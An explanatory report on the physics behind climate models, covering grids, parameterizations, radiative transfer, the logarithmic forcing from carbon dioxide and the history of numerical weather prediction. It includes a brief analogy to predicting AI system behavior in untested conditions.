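# Why climate models are trusted for their physics, and whether models of AI behavior can be trusted without it

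## What a climate model is and what it means to trust one

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice by solving equations on a three-dimensional grid. Scientists use it to predict how the climate will behave under conditions nobody has observed, such as an atmosphere with twice the preindustrial level of carbon dioxide. They can't check these predictions in advance, but one reason they give for trusting them is that the model is based on first principles, meaning laws such as conservation of energy that physicists established independently of climate data. People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence want similar predictions about AI systems that don't yet exist, or about situations no AI system has yet met, but they have no comparable scientific laws to start from. How far anyone could trust those predictions therefore depends partly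 on how much physics contributes to trust in climate models.

### The grid and the time step

Climate modeling grew out of weather forecasting. In *The physics of climate modeling*, the NASA climatologist Gavin Schmidt (2007) traces it to schemes from the 1920s for calculating the next day's weather, which were not practical until the 1960s, when computers could handle even a minimal description of a weather system. The models of about 1975 covered only the atmosphere, according to RealClimate (2008), a blog by climate scientists. Modelers added a simple upper ocean and sea ice by the mid-1980s, and full coupled oceans in the 1990s. *The Philosophy of Climate Science*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that by 2020, 35 groups had submitted 89 model versions to the sixth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), in which every group runs the same standard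 experiments. Many of these versions share assumptions and algorithms, so they are not all independent.

The program divides the atmosphere into boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science*, a typical box is about 100 km wide, there are about 50 layers of boxes, and the program moves the whole atmosphere forward 10 to 30 minutes at a time. At that spacing, covering the Earth's surface takes about 51,000 columns, or some two and a half million boxes for the air alone. Each box holds only one value for each variable, such as temperature or humidity, so the grid is too coarse to represent an individual thunderstorm ten kilometers across. Simulating a century at 30-minute steps takes about 1.75 million steps, which take a supercomputer weeks or months.

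The dynamical core is the part of the program that solves the equations of fluid motion. In each step, it computes how air moves from box to box and how much heat, moisture and momentum the air carries. Its equations express conservation of momentum, mass and energy, and include an equation of state, which relates the air's pressure to its density and temperature. Some processes are too small or too intricate for the grid to represent, such as radiation passing through the air, clouds forming and rain falling. For each of these, modelers supply a parameterization, a formula that estimates the process's average effect over a box from the quantities the grid does represent.

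Schmidt illustrates this with cloud cover. Cloudiness rises with humidity, so a modeler can build a formula on that relation, even though no clean rule links a box's average humidity to the share of it that clouds cover. The formulas in use are much more elaborate. The program then adds the estimated effects to the grid values, warming one box a little and drying another, and starts the next step from the updated values.

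### Weather forecasts and projections

Nearly the same program can forecast the weather or project the climate of 2100. Britain's Hadley Centre was using one model for both in 2009, when RealClimate published a second set of answers. The two uses address different questions. A forecaster starts with the best available picture of today's atmosphere and uses the model to predict its state tomorrow, which mathematicians call an initial value problem. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, differences too small to notice at the start lead to entirely different weather in a week or so.

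Climate modelers work within this limit by calculating averages over decades, and the spread around them, given outside conditions such as sunlight and the composition of the air. Schmidt classes this as a boundary value problem. We can't predict the weather in Chicago on a given day next January, but we know that January there will be colder than July because of the angle of the sun. Greenhouse gases, like the sun's angle, are a condition that shifts the statistics.

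Future emissions depend on what people decide, so modelers assume a scenario and compute what follows from it. The 2021 *Glossary* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, calls the simulated response to such a scenario a projection and reserves "prediction" for an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve. A forecast for tomorrow can be checked tomorrow, but a projection for 2100 can be fully tested only in 2100, and only if the world has followed the scenario. Skill at short-range forecasting also does not guarantee skill at simulating climate. RealClimate observed that the best weather models often reproduce long-term averages much worse than the best climate models do.

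### Three classes of physics

Schmidt sorts the physics in a climate model into three classes, which differ in how much they depend on measurement and approximation.

One class consists of exact laws, such as conservation of energy, momentum and mass. It also includes anything calculated from them, like the orbital mechanics that determines how much sunlight reaches each latitude in each season. Nobody fitted these laws to climate records, and they will hold in a warmer climate as they do in the present one.

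Another class is physics that scientists know well in theory but that a computer can only approximate. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of a fluid at every point in space, but the program has only one value per box. Similarly, a full radiation calculation would follow absorption at more than 10,000 wavelengths, but a climate model generally groups them into 30 to 50 bands and gets very nearly the same answer, as RealClimate explains. For radiation, at least, modelers can measure the error by comparing the two calculations.

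The remaining class consists of empirical formulas. Evaporation from the sea is a turbulent affair that no climate model follows in detail, so modelers estimate it from large-scale conditions. A common form is

E = ρ C U (q_s − q_a),

where E is the rate of evaporation, ρ the density of the air, U the wind speed, q_s the humidity of saturated air at the temperature of the sea surface, and q_a the actual humidity of the air above. The formula makes physical sense, since dry wind over warm water ought to evaporate more. But the coefficient C comes from measurements at sea. The rate at which cloud turns to rain is another quantity that modelers know only empirically.

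These classes do not match the division between the dynamical core and the parameterizations. The core contains exact laws in approximate form, so its equations still introduce error. The parameterizations include radiation, for which the theory is very strong, and rain formation, for which it is weaker, so a parameterized process is not necessarily a guess. According to RealClimate in 2008, modelers were still a long way from "a true first principles calculation" of the climate.

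The laws apply box by box, but the results people want to know about appear at the scale of the planet. Schmidt's example is the belt of tropical rain that circles the Earth near the equator. No formula in the program describes this belt. It emerges from the seasonal cycle of sunlight, the behavior of moist rising air, the Earth's rotation and other factors, and a modeler runs the program to find out whether it comes out right.

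### Extrapolation

Extrapolation means using a model under conditions outside the range used to build, fit or test it. Machine-learning researchers call such conditions out-of-distribution. Every projection of strong warming is an extrapolation, because nobody has measured an Earth like the one it describes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Arctic sea ice. A model calibrated on a world with an ice-covered Arctic Ocean may do badly once the ice has gone and different processes govern the region.

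A model can fit past warming and still be wrong about future warming, as an example with invented numbers shows. Radiative forcing is the change, in watts per square meter, that an outside factor such as added carbon dioxide makes to the Earth's energy balance. Suppose model A warms by 0.5 °C for each watt of forcing and model B by 1 °C. A's builders estimate the past forcing at 2 watts and B's builders at 1 watt, because they disagree about how much sunlight industrial haze has reflected. Both models then reproduce 1 °C of past warming exactly, but for a future forcing of 6 watts, A predicts 3 °C of warming and B predicts 6 °C.

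Real models have shown a milder version of this. In a comment on RealClimate's 2008 page, a climate modeler who signed as Herve pointed out that different models captured late twentieth-century warming even though they used or computed different forcings. He gave this as a reason for being less enthusiastic than his colleagues about how the field builds and evaluates its models, though he did not doubt the global, long-term projections.

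RealClimate's case for physics addresses this difficulty. A statistical model summarizes how quantities have moved together so far. It works as long as things do not change much, but the old relations may break if the system itself changes. A physical model is meant to capture the cause behind the relation, and the cause is less likely to change. For example, Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration gives accurate results in settings unrelated to the data Newton had.

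The argument is sound for conservation of energy. It is weaker for the coefficient in the evaporation formula, which is itself a statistical fit. Modelers have reason to expect the coefficient to hold over a warmer sea, because turbulent air should behave there much as it does now, but they could be wrong. RealClimate defends the models on the grounds that modelers fit such formulas to individual processes and never to the global temperature trend. That avoids the crudest kind of circularity, but each fitted formula might still fail in a warmer climate. The climate scientist Reto Knutti, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wants models to "do the right thing for the right reason" because people intend to use them beyond the conditions in which they were tested.

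### The IPCC's grounds for confidence

In 2007, the IPCC gave a general audience three reasons for confidence in climate models, in *How Reliable Are the Models Used to Make Projections of Future Climate Change?* The models are based on established physical laws and many observations. They simulate the present climate well in many respects, including the large-scale patterns of temperature, rain, wind and ocean currents and the advance and retreat of the monsoons. They also reproduce features of past climates, such as the cooling of the oceans in the last ice age, 21,000 years ago, and they reproduce the temperature trend of the past century when modelers include both human and natural influences.

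A model's fit to the present climate is weak evidence that it can extrapolate, as models A and B illustrate. Past climates are a better test. Changes since instruments came into use have been small compared with those projected for this century, so RealClimate recommends testing models against older and larger changes. An ice age lies far outside the modern record, so a model that gets it roughly right has passed a real test of extrapolation. But the ice age was colder than today, with less carbon dioxide in the air instead of more, and scientists know its temperatures only through uncertain reconstructions. Much of the trust in projections therefore still depends on the physical laws in the models.

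The IPCC acknowledged that the models only approximate many important small-scale processes, rather than calculating them directly from those laws. It identified clouds, and how they respond to warming, as a significant source of uncertainty. As a result, it said, different models still gave a substantial range of warming for the same greenhouse forcing. They disagreed about climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, but all of them showed substantial warming.

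The IPCC's 2013 report rated the real outcome for global temperature only "likely" to fall within the range that held 90 percent of model results. In IPCC usage, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, whereas taking the spread of the models at face value would have given 90 percent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that confidence in continued warming usually comes more from understanding the greenhouse effect, with which the models agree, than from the models' output.

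### Adequacy for purpose

The IPCC's confidence in 2007 was higher for temperature than for rainfall, and higher for continents than for smaller regions, differences that a single grade for a whole model would hide. The philosopher Wendy Parker has argued that we should ask whether a climate model is adequate for a stated purpose, rather than the usual question of whether the data confirm it, since everybody knows that every climate model is false in some respects. The same model might be adequate for projecting the rise in global mean temperature by 2100 under a given scenario but inadequate for projecting global rainfall. It will certainly be inadequate for telling a homeowner about the future climate of one valley, because the valley is smaller than one of the model's grid boxes.

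Climate scientists sometimes work this way already. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, a 2022 conference abstract, describes how they gave some CMIP6 models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. This approach requires users to say which past successes are evidence that a model suits their purpose, and the philosopher Joel Katzav doubts that anybody can usually do so for long-range projections. He would use climate models only to show a range of possible futures, though that is itself a purpose for which a model could be adequate.

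### Models of AI behavior

Anyone who wants to predict what AI will do faces the same problem. Because engineers call a trained network a "model", this report calls the network together with its tools an "AI system". A model of AI behavior is any theory, formula or fitted trend from which a person can work out what an AI system will do in untested conditions. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate key indicators of how valid the results of present and future AI will be, whether for one user's single task or for the whole field several years ahead. An average score is not enough for this. The paper gives the example of six imaginary AI systems that drive cars equally well on average, though some are much easier to predict than others. A passenger would want to know how well the system will drive on a particular road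 in particular weather. The predictions most in demand concern AI systems that no company has trained yet and situations that no tester has staged, so a good record on past tests leaves the same gap as a good fit to twentieth-century temperatures. Climate modelers fill part of that gap with conservation of energy, but nobody has yet derived the behavior of an AI system from a law established before AI systems existed.

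## Radiative transfer: how the greenhouse effect is calculated

Radiation is the part of a climate model that depends most on established physical laws. Almost all the energy entering or leaving the Earth is sunlight or infrared radiation, and physicists worked out in the laboratory, without reference to the climate, how matter absorbs and emits both. Climate scientists can use those laws to calculate how much extra energy the Earth retains when carbon dioxide increases. Calculating how much the surface then warms requires assumptions beyond the laws of radiation.

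### The energy balance of the planet

The simplest climate calculation treats the whole Earth as one object with a single temperature. Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square meter that faces the sun. The Earth intercepts it over a disk, but the planet's surface has four times the area of that disk, so the average is 340 W/m². The Earth's albedo, the share of sunlight it reflects, is about 0.3, which leaves 238 W/m² for it to absorb. If its temperature is steady, it must radiate the same amount to space. A perfect emitter at temperature T radiates σT⁴, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m² per K⁴, so

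(1 − 0.3) × 1361 / 4 = σT⁴,

which gives T ≈ 255 K, or −18 °C. (A kelvin, K, is the same size as a degree Celsius.)

The average surface temperature is about 288 K, which is 33 K warmer than the calculated temperature, and this difference is the greenhouse effect. The Earth radiates about 238 W/m² to space, as the calculation requires, but much of that comes from cold air several kilometers up, because greenhouse gases absorb most of the infrared radiation from the ground. Added carbon dioxide makes the air more opaque, so more of the escaping radiation comes from high, cold air, which emits less than the warm surface. The Earth then absorbs more energy than it emits and warms until the two balance again. The initial shortfall in emission is the radiative forcing.

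### From absorption lines to a forcing

A carbon dioxide molecule absorbs infrared radiation only at wavelengths whose photons have the right energy to move it from one state of vibration and rotation to another. Each of these transitions produces an absorption line. Spectroscopists measure the lines in the laboratory and collect them in databases, and a full calculation for the atmosphere includes millions of them. The most important carbon dioxide lines form a band around 15 microns, near the peak of the infrared radiation that the Earth emits.

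Quantum mechanics explains the shape of this band. *Fermi Resonance and the Quantum Mechanical Basis of Global Warming* (Wordsworth, Seeley and Shine, 2024) traces it to a coincidence in the molecule: one of its stretching vibrations has almost exactly twice the frequency of its bending vibration, so the two interact and spread the absorption over a wider range. Climate scientists could therefore estimate the forcing from the molecule's structure alone, but they use the measured lines because these are more accurate.

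Collisions between molecules broaden each line. A common approximation for its shape is

κ = (S/π) × γ / [γ² + (ν − ν_c)²],

where κ is the absorption coefficient, ν the wavenumber (the number of waves per centimeter), ν_c the center of the line, S its strength and γ its width, which grows in proportion to the air pressure. According to Romps, Seeley and Edman, in *Why the Forcing from Carbon Dioxide Scales as the Logarithm* (2022), physicists can derive this shape from first principles with some approximations, and measurements support it out to about a hundred line widths from the center. Farther out, the most detailed codes apply corrections, so even this calculation is not pure theory.

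The next step is to follow a beam of infrared radiation upward through the air. Schwarzschild's equation, named after the German astronomer Karl Schwarzschild, gives the change in the beam at a single wavelength:

dI/dτ = B(T) − I.

Here I is the intensity of the beam, and B(T) is the intensity a perfect emitter would have at the air's temperature. The optical depth τ measures how much absorbing material the beam has passed through. Suppose a beam of 100 units enters a thin layer with an optical depth of 0.1, cold enough that B is 80 units. The layer absorbs about 10 units and emits about 8, so about 98 continue upward. If the air were as warm as the ground, it would emit as much as it absorbed, and adding carbon dioxide would not change the beam.

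A line-by-line code, the most exact kind of radiation program, repeats this calculation for every layer from the ground to space at many closely spaced wavelengths, then adds up the results. Romps and his colleagues sampled 40,001 wavenumbers in the 15-micron band alone. A scientist finds the forcing by running the code with the old and new amounts of carbon dioxide and subtracting one result from the other. The code uses the spectroscopic data and a description of the atmosphere, such as its temperature and humidity at each height, but not the record of global warming.

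### Why every doubling adds about the same forcing

A simple formula dating from 1998 summarizes the results of such calculations for carbon dioxide:

ΔF = 5.35 ln(C/C₀),

where ΔF is the forcing in W/m², C₀ the original concentration and C the new one. A doubling gives 5.35 × ln 2, or about 3.7 W/m². The rise from 280 parts per million (ppm) before industrialization to 415 ppm gives 2.1 W/m². The coefficient 5.35 is a fit, but a fit to the output of radiation codes instead of to climate records.

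The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave 3.93 ± 0.47 W/m² for a doubling of CO2. The older figure includes the effect of cooling in the stratosphere, the layer that begins roughly 10 to 15 km up. The newer one also includes quick changes in the lower atmosphere and its clouds that occur before the surface warms. This makes it a better guide to eventual warming, but scientists need full climate models to calculate those quick changes, so the newer figure depends less purely on the laws of radiation.

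The forcing is logarithmic because of the shape of the absorption band. At the center of the band, a single meter of air near the ground is almost opaque, whereas at the edges the entire atmosphere is almost transparent. The absorption falls off roughly exponentially in between. *A Net Flux-Weighted Analytical Generalization of the Greenhouse Effect* (2026) contains a short derivation of what follows. At a distance x from the center of the band, the optical depth of the whole atmosphere is

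τ = C k₀ m e^(−α|x|),

where m is the mass of air in the column, k₀ the strength of absorption at the center and α the rate at which it falls off. The boundary between opaque and transparent lies where τ = 1. Solving for x gives

x_c = ln(C k₀ m) / α.

Doubling C moves this boundary outward by ln 2/α, no matter how much carbon dioxide the air held at the start.

Romps and his colleagues calculated this effect for a dry, cloudless atmosphere. With their fitted rate of decay, each doubling of CO₂ shifts about 17 of the band's 400 wavenumbers from emitting at the surface temperature of 289 K to emitting at the stratosphere's 205 K. This reduces emission to space by about 0.3 W/m² per wavenumber, or about 5 W/m² in total. They compare the band to a freight train that runs from the ground up into the stratosphere and moves forward one car with each doubling.

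Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same forcing only because the gas meets several conditions, which Romps and his colleagues find hold from about 4 to 4,096 ppm. Below that range, even the most strongly absorbed wavelengths escape from too low in the atmosphere. Above it, other absorption bands start to contribute substantially. Within the range, using a realistic temperature profile, the most effective doubling produced only about 1.25 times the forcing of the least effective one. If carbon dioxide absorbed very weakly, its forcing would be proportional to its concentration, and the last doubling in the range would produce 512 times the forcing of the first.

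The physics matters a great deal for extrapolation. If somebody knew the forcing only at 280 and 415 ppm and drew a straight line between them, the line would stay within about 0.1 W/m² of the logarithmic formula over that range. At 1,120 ppm, four times the preindustrial level, the line would give 13.1 W/m² and the formula 7.4. Past data alone would barely distinguish the two, but physicists can tell which is right from the spectrum of carbon dioxide.

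Scientists agree that the forcing is logarithmic but have disagreed about why. In a rival account, the cause is that temperature falls steadily with height in the lower atmosphere, so each doubling of the gas raises the level of emission by an equal step, into air that is colder by an equal amount. Romps and his colleagues tested this with imaginary atmospheres. When they put a uniformly cold atmosphere directly on a warm surface, the forcing remained logarithmic, though temperature no longer fell steadily with height. When they kept a realistic lower atmosphere but made the stratosphere as warm as the surface, a doubling produced no forcing. This is strong evidence against the rival account for carbon dioxide. Czarnecki, Polvani and Pincus (2025), in *Analytical Models of Instantaneous Radiative Forcing across Opacity Regimes*, also relate the forcing to the temperature difference between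 surface and stratosphere. A later article by Yan-Ting Chen and others still described two schools of thought on what produces the forcing.

### Warming before feedbacks

The energy balance also gives a first estimate of warming. At 255 K, one more degree increases the Earth's emission by 4σT³, or about 3.7 W/m², so a forcing of 3.7 W/m² would cause about 1 K of warming. The real Earth emits from many heights and latitudes at different temperatures. Accounting for this variation lowers the increase in emission to about 3.2 W/m² per degree, which raises the estimate to about 1.2 K.

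The 1.2 K estimate is reliable for an artificial Earth where nothing changes except temperature. On the real Earth, warming also alters other things that affect the energy balance, such as the amount of water vapor in the air. These changes are called feedbacks because they in turn increase or reduce the warming. How much the real Earth warms therefore depends on the feedbacks.

### Manabe and Wetherald's column of air

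Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published the first physically sound estimate that included water vapor in 1967. Manabe later shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, largely for this line of work, according to *Manabe’s Radiative–Convective Equilibrium* (Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy, 2022). The model represented the entire atmosphere as one column of air with average conditions. At each step, it calculated how radiation heated or cooled every layer, accounting for water vapor, carbon dioxide and ozone. Radiation alone would make the air near the ground so much warmer than the air above that it would rise and mix. Wherever the temperature fell with height by more than 6.5 K per kilometer, the model reduced the drop to that rate. It repeated these steps until the column emitted as much energy as it absorbed.

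Manabe and Wetherald then doubled the carbon dioxide under two assumptions about humidity. When they kept the absolute amount of water vapor fixed, the surface warmed by about 1.3 K, close to the estimate without feedbacks. When they kept the relative humidity fixed, so that the air always held the same fraction of the vapor it could hold, the surface warmed by just over 2.3 K. Nearly half of the warming in the second case came from assuming fixed relative humidity.

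Part of that assumption follows from thermodynamics, which determines how much vapor air can hold. The limit rises by about 7 percent for each degree of warming. But how close the air comes to the limit depends on how it circulates, and no law requires relative humidity to stay the same. Jeevanjee and his colleagues explain why constant relative humidity was still the natural choice. If the amount of vapor stayed fixed as the climate cooled, some regions would permanently hold more vapor than air can hold, which makes no physical sense, and it would be odd to adopt a different rule for warming. Manabe and Wetherald also pointed out that relative humidity changes little between summer and winter, even though temperatures and winds change a lot. Later tests with three-dimensional models and observations have supported the assumption well, but that support is empirical and came mostly after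 1967.

The limit of 6.5 K per kilometer is also an assumption, taken from the average atmosphere. It replaces the rising and sinking air that a full climate model is meant to simulate. It works on average because the surface and the lower atmosphere exchange heat so readily that one can't warm much without the other. In polar winters and where cold water wells up in tropical seas, they exchange heat less readily and the assumption fails.

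Leaving out that link had already led Fritz Möller to a bad answer in 1963. His calculation included the extra water vapor, but he balanced energy at the surface and neglected convection, the upward transport of heat by moving air. He found that temperature was extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide, a result that disappeared when Manabe and Wetherald balanced the whole column. Better spectroscopy would not have corrected Möller's error, which lay in how he connected radiation to the rest of the climate.

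The column model also predicted that the stratosphere would cool as the surface warmed. Convection hardly reaches the stratosphere, so its temperature depends mainly on the balance between the radiation it absorbs and emits. Extra carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere by emitting more energy to space. This prediction follows much more directly from the physics of radiation than the 2.3 K estimate does, and it barely depends on the humidity of the air below. Satellites and other instruments have since recorded the cooling, though ozone loss caused some of it, especially lower in the stratosphere. The cooling is a useful test because a brighter sun would have warmed both the surface and the stratosphere.

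Manabe and Wetherald's estimate of surface warming is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. Their clear-sky result was close to 3 K, today's central estimate of climate sensitivity, but Jeevanjee and his colleagues point out that this agreement came partly from errors that canceled. The calculation left out the extra warming from changes in clouds and from melting ice and snow, and mistakes in the radiation code, which Manabe corrected in 1971, made up for the omission.

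### Fast codes and their errors

A line-by-line code is too slow for a climate model, so modelers group the wavelengths into bands. Within each band, the absorption coefficient rises and falls sharply at every line. A standard method sorts its values from smallest to largest, which turns a jagged curve into a smooth one that a few points can represent. The method assumes that sorting puts the wavelengths in the same order at every height, which is only approximately true.

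Scientists can measure how much accuracy this loses. Pincus, Buehler and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmark Calculations of Radiative Forcing by Greenhouse Gases*, started with 823,680 descriptions of real atmospheric columns from 2014 and selected 100 that together reproduced the global average to within about 0.01 W/m². Researchers at five institutions ran six highly detailed codes on these columns, under present-day conditions and with various changes to the gases, temperature and humidity. For the increase in greenhouse gases since preindustrial times, the average forcing from infrared radiation was 2.83 W/m². The standard deviation among the codes was less than 0.025 W/m², or under 1 percent of that average.

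The fast codes were less accurate. Recently developed ones typically had errors of about 0.1 W/m², at least four times the spread among the detailed codes. An older, widely used code, RRTMG, had errors from almost zero to 0.6 W/m², depending on which change the researchers tested. Those changes included an eightfold increase in carbon dioxide, so 0.6 W/m² is not its error for a doubling. Still, an error of that size is about as large as the forcing from all the methane that people have added to the air.

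The benchmark also confirmed that forcing increases with the logarithm of carbon dioxide concentration. Three successive doublings added 2.71, 2.73 and 2.77 W/m². These values are lower than 3.7 W/m² because they describe clear skies at the instant the gas increases, before the stratosphere cools. In clear air, that cooling raises the forcing from present-day carbon dioxide by more than half, while clouds reduce the instantaneous forcing from greenhouse gases by about a quarter.

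Complete climate models differ far more than the detailed codes do. Their forcings from the same increase in carbon dioxide have varied by around 35 percent of the average, a spread that hardly changed in nearly three decades. Pincus and his colleagues attribute the spread partly to radiation codes that approximate the known physics poorly, and partly to differences in the clouds, humidity and temperature that the models simulate. They conclude that the spread is much larger than the true uncertainty.

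But the law makes a bad approximation easy to detect, even for a climate that nobody has seen. *Narrowing the Uncertainty in Radiative Forcing*, a conference abstract, explains that modelers tune fast codes to the present day. Researchers then test these codes under conditions ranging from the last ice age to eight times the preindustrial level of carbon dioxide. No one has measured radiation in such an atmosphere, but a line-by-line code can calculate it more exactly than the fast codes do, so researchers can compare the two to test directly how well the fast codes extrapolate.

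Agreement among the detailed codes is limited evidence of their accuracy because they share the same theory and much of the same laboratory data. If the data contained a mistake, all six codes would probably reproduce it. Pincus and his colleagues therefore describe their result as high precision and warn against treating it as proof of accuracy. To establish accuracy, scientists need to measure the atmosphere itself.

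### Measuring the forcing from the ground

Feldman, Collins and colleagues (2015), in *Observational determination of surface radiative forcing by CO2 from 2000 to 2010*, used instruments pointed at the sky to record how much infrared radiation came down at each wavelength. They did this at two American research sites, on the Southern Great Plains and the North Slope of Alaska. Carbon dioxide rose by 22 ppm between 2000 and 2010.

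The effect of that rise was small compared with the effects of changing temperature and humidity, so the researchers had to isolate it. They selected times without clouds and used weather balloons to find the temperature and humidity of the air overhead. They then used a line-by-line code to calculate the radiation this air would have sent down if carbon dioxide had stayed at 370 ppm, and subtracted the result from the measured radiation.

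The remainder grew by 0.2 W/m² over the decade at both sites, with uncertainties of 0.06 and 0.07 W/m². It also rose and fell with the seasons, as plants took up carbon dioxide in spring and released it in autumn. This method relies on the same kind of code it is meant to test. But an error in the calibration, temperature or humidity would have produced trends at other wavelengths too, and the significant trends appeared only where carbon dioxide absorbs.

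The measurement checks the coefficient 5.35 only indirectly. The formula gives 0.31 W/m² for a rise from 370 to 392 ppm, but that is the change in the balance at the top of the lower atmosphere, averaged over the globe and including clouds. Feldman and his colleagues measured clear skies from the ground at two places, where theory predicts a smaller forcing. They confirmed that the codes correctly calculate the effect of added carbon dioxide on radiation in the open air. Their measurements do not show how much the surface warms in response.

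## Fluid dynamics: solving the equations of motion on a grid

How much the surface warms, and where, depends partly on how winds and ocean currents carry heat and moisture. A climate model's dynamical core computes this motion from laws physicists knew by the end of the nineteenth century. To apply those laws on a grid, modelers replace them with equations designed to approximate them closely.

### The equations for the atmosphere

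In the early 1900s, the Norwegian scientist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather by calculation. According to *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling* (Lynch, 2007), he listed seven unknowns: pressure, temperature, density, humidity and the three components of the wind. He therefore needed seven equations. He got six right, but for the seventh he chose the second law of thermodynamics instead of an equation for water. A common modern version of the set follows, with the horizontal law counting as two equations.

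| Law | Equation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal momentum | Dv/Dt = −(1/ρ)∇p − f k × v + F | Air accelerates from high pressure toward low, the Earth's rotation turns it, and friction slows it. |
| Vertical momentum | ∂p/∂z = −ρg | The pressure at each height supports the weight of the air above. |
| Mass | ∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρu) | Density rises where more air flows in than out. |
| Energy | c_p DT/Dt = (1/ρ) Dp/Dt + Q | Air warms when something compresses or heats it. |
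| Moisture | Dq/Dt = S | Vapor increases by evaporation and decreases by condensation. |
| Gas law | p = ρRT | Pressure rises with density and temperature. |

Here v is the horizontal wind, u the three-dimensional wind, ρ density, p pressure, T temperature, q humidity, z height and g gravity. R and c_p are measured constants for air, f is the strength of the turning effect of Earth's rotation at a given latitude, and k points straight up. D/Dt is the rate of change in a moving parcel of air. The equations are nonlinear because the wind carries its own momentum as well as heat and moisture, and nobody can solve them by hand except in special cases.

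The friction F, the heating Q and the moisture source S come from other parts of the program, mainly the radiation code and the other parameterizations. The dynamical core can't calculate a climate without them.

The equation for vertical momentum is already an approximation. Air over a box 100 km wide accelerates up or down so little, compared with gravity, that modelers drop the acceleration. This hydrostatic assumption fails inside a thunderstorm, so models with much finer grids keep the full vertical equation. Modelers also treat all the air as equally far from the Earth's center, because about 99 percent of it lies within 30 km of the ground and the Earth's radius is about 6,370 km. They leave out some small effects of the Earth's rotation on vertical motion as well.

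### Replacing the equations with arithmetic

To put these equations on a computer, modelers replace each rate of change with a difference between neighboring boxes or successive time steps. Take a row of boxes, each 100 km wide, with a wind of 10 m/s blowing along it. A simple rule for the temperature is

T_i(new) = T_i − (uΔt/Δx)(T_i − T_(i−1)),

where T_i is the temperature in one box, T_(i−1) the temperature in the box upwind, u the wind speed, Δx the width of a box and Δt the time step. With a step of 330 seconds, uΔt/Δx is 0.033, so at each step the wind replaces 3.3 percent of the air in a box with air from upwind.

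Suppose the first box is at 0 °C and all the others are at 10 °C. After one step, the second box has cooled to 9.67 °C. After two steps, or 11 minutes, the third box has also cooled, by about 0.01 °C. Real cold air moving at 10 m/s would need almost three hours to cross the second box and reach the third. The rule blurs the front as though the air were mixing sideways, although the law includes no such mixing. Modelers have more accurate rules, but each has side effects.

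A rule can also fail completely. The one above is explicit, meaning that it computes new values only from old ones, and each box uses only the box next to it. If a wave crosses more than one box in a single step, the program can't keep up with it, and errors grow. The mathematicians Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy found this limit in the 1920s:

cΔt/Δx ≤ 1,

where c is the speed of the fastest wave. The fastest waves that the hydrostatic equations allow travel at about 300 m/s. On a 100 km grid, the longest stable step is therefore 100,000/300, or about 330 seconds.

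Doubling the step to 667 seconds changes the rule for a wave moving at 300 m/s to T_i(new) = 2T_(i−1) − T_i. Suppose the boxes are alternately 0.01 too high and 0.01 too low. After one step, a box that was 0.01 too high has an error of 2 × (−0.01) − 0.01, or −0.03. The errors triple at every step, so after ten steps, less than two hours of simulated time, they reach about 590.

Climate models with 100 km boxes nevertheless take steps of 10 to 30 minutes. In many of them, a semi-implicit scheme makes this possible. It calculates the fast waves partly from their values at the end of the step, so it has to solve for all the boxes at once. The scheme keeps the run stable but makes the fast waves travel too slowly. Modelers accept this error because those waves have little effect on the weather. According to Lynch, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), one of the leading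 forecasting centers, was using such a scheme in 2007.

### Richardson's forecast

The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate the weather before there were computers. When he joined Britain's Meteorological Office in 1913, forecasters there searched an index of old weather maps for one that resembled the current map, and assumed that the weather would develop as it had then. Richardson pointed out that astronomers don't predict the positions of the planets this way. The same arrangement of stars and planets never occurs twice, and he saw no reason why the same weather map should. This was an early argument for using laws instead of past patterns when conditions are new.

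In 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson published a worked example that he had calculated by hand for two points in central Europe. He calculated that surface pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals (hPa) in six hours, about a seventh of its normal value, but the measured pressure had hardly changed.

Richardson's error came from his starting data and his extrapolation, not from the equations. His starting winds were slightly out of balance with his starting pressures, and in the equations such an imbalance produces large, fast waves. These waves made the pressure change rapidly at the first instant, and he extended that rate over six hours. This is like timing how fast one wave lifts the water at the seaside and concluding that the tide will rise at that rate all afternoon.

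Lynch confirmed this explanation by rebuilding the calculation on a computer, using Richardson's grid and essentially the same equations. From the original data, he obtained a pressure rise of 145.4 hPa, compared with Richardson's 145.1. When he filtered the fast oscillations out of the starting data and reran the same program, the pressure fell by 0.9 hPa, a reasonable value. Richardson's time step also exceeded the stability limit, but as American Scientist points out, he took only one step, so growing errors can't explain his result.

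### The first computer forecasts

Jule Charney, who led a group of meteorologists at Princeton, got around the fast waves by changing the equations so that they no longer had such waves as solutions. The simplest version was

d(ζ + f)/dt = 0,

where ζ is the spin of the air relative to the ground and f is the spin it has from the Earth's rotation. Air that moves toward the North Pole gains f, so it must lose ζ. This equation contains no temperature, moisture or vertical motion.

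Charney's group made the first one-day forecast on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, in April 1950, according to *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction* by NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency. The group made four one-day forecasts in all. Each took about 24 hours to compute, so the computer barely kept pace with the weather. The forecasts predicted the large-scale winds in the middle of the atmosphere reasonably well.

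Adding more physics made forecasts worse at first. Models with several layers consistently did worse than Charney's single equation, and American forecasters were still using a single-layer model when they began regular operations in 1958. The fuller equations, close to Richardson's, came into routine use in Germany and the United States only in 1966, after meteorologists had learned to balance the starting data. American forecasts improved immediately.

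### Phillips, Arakawa and long runs

Norman Phillips ran the first long simulation of the atmosphere's general circulation and published it in 1956. His model had two layers, a grid of 16 by 17 points and very simple physics. He started it with a smooth west-to-east flow and small random disturbances. Over about a month of simulated time, a wave 6,000 km long developed. Its exchanges of energy resembled those of real storms outside the tropics, although Phillips had not put any storms into the model.

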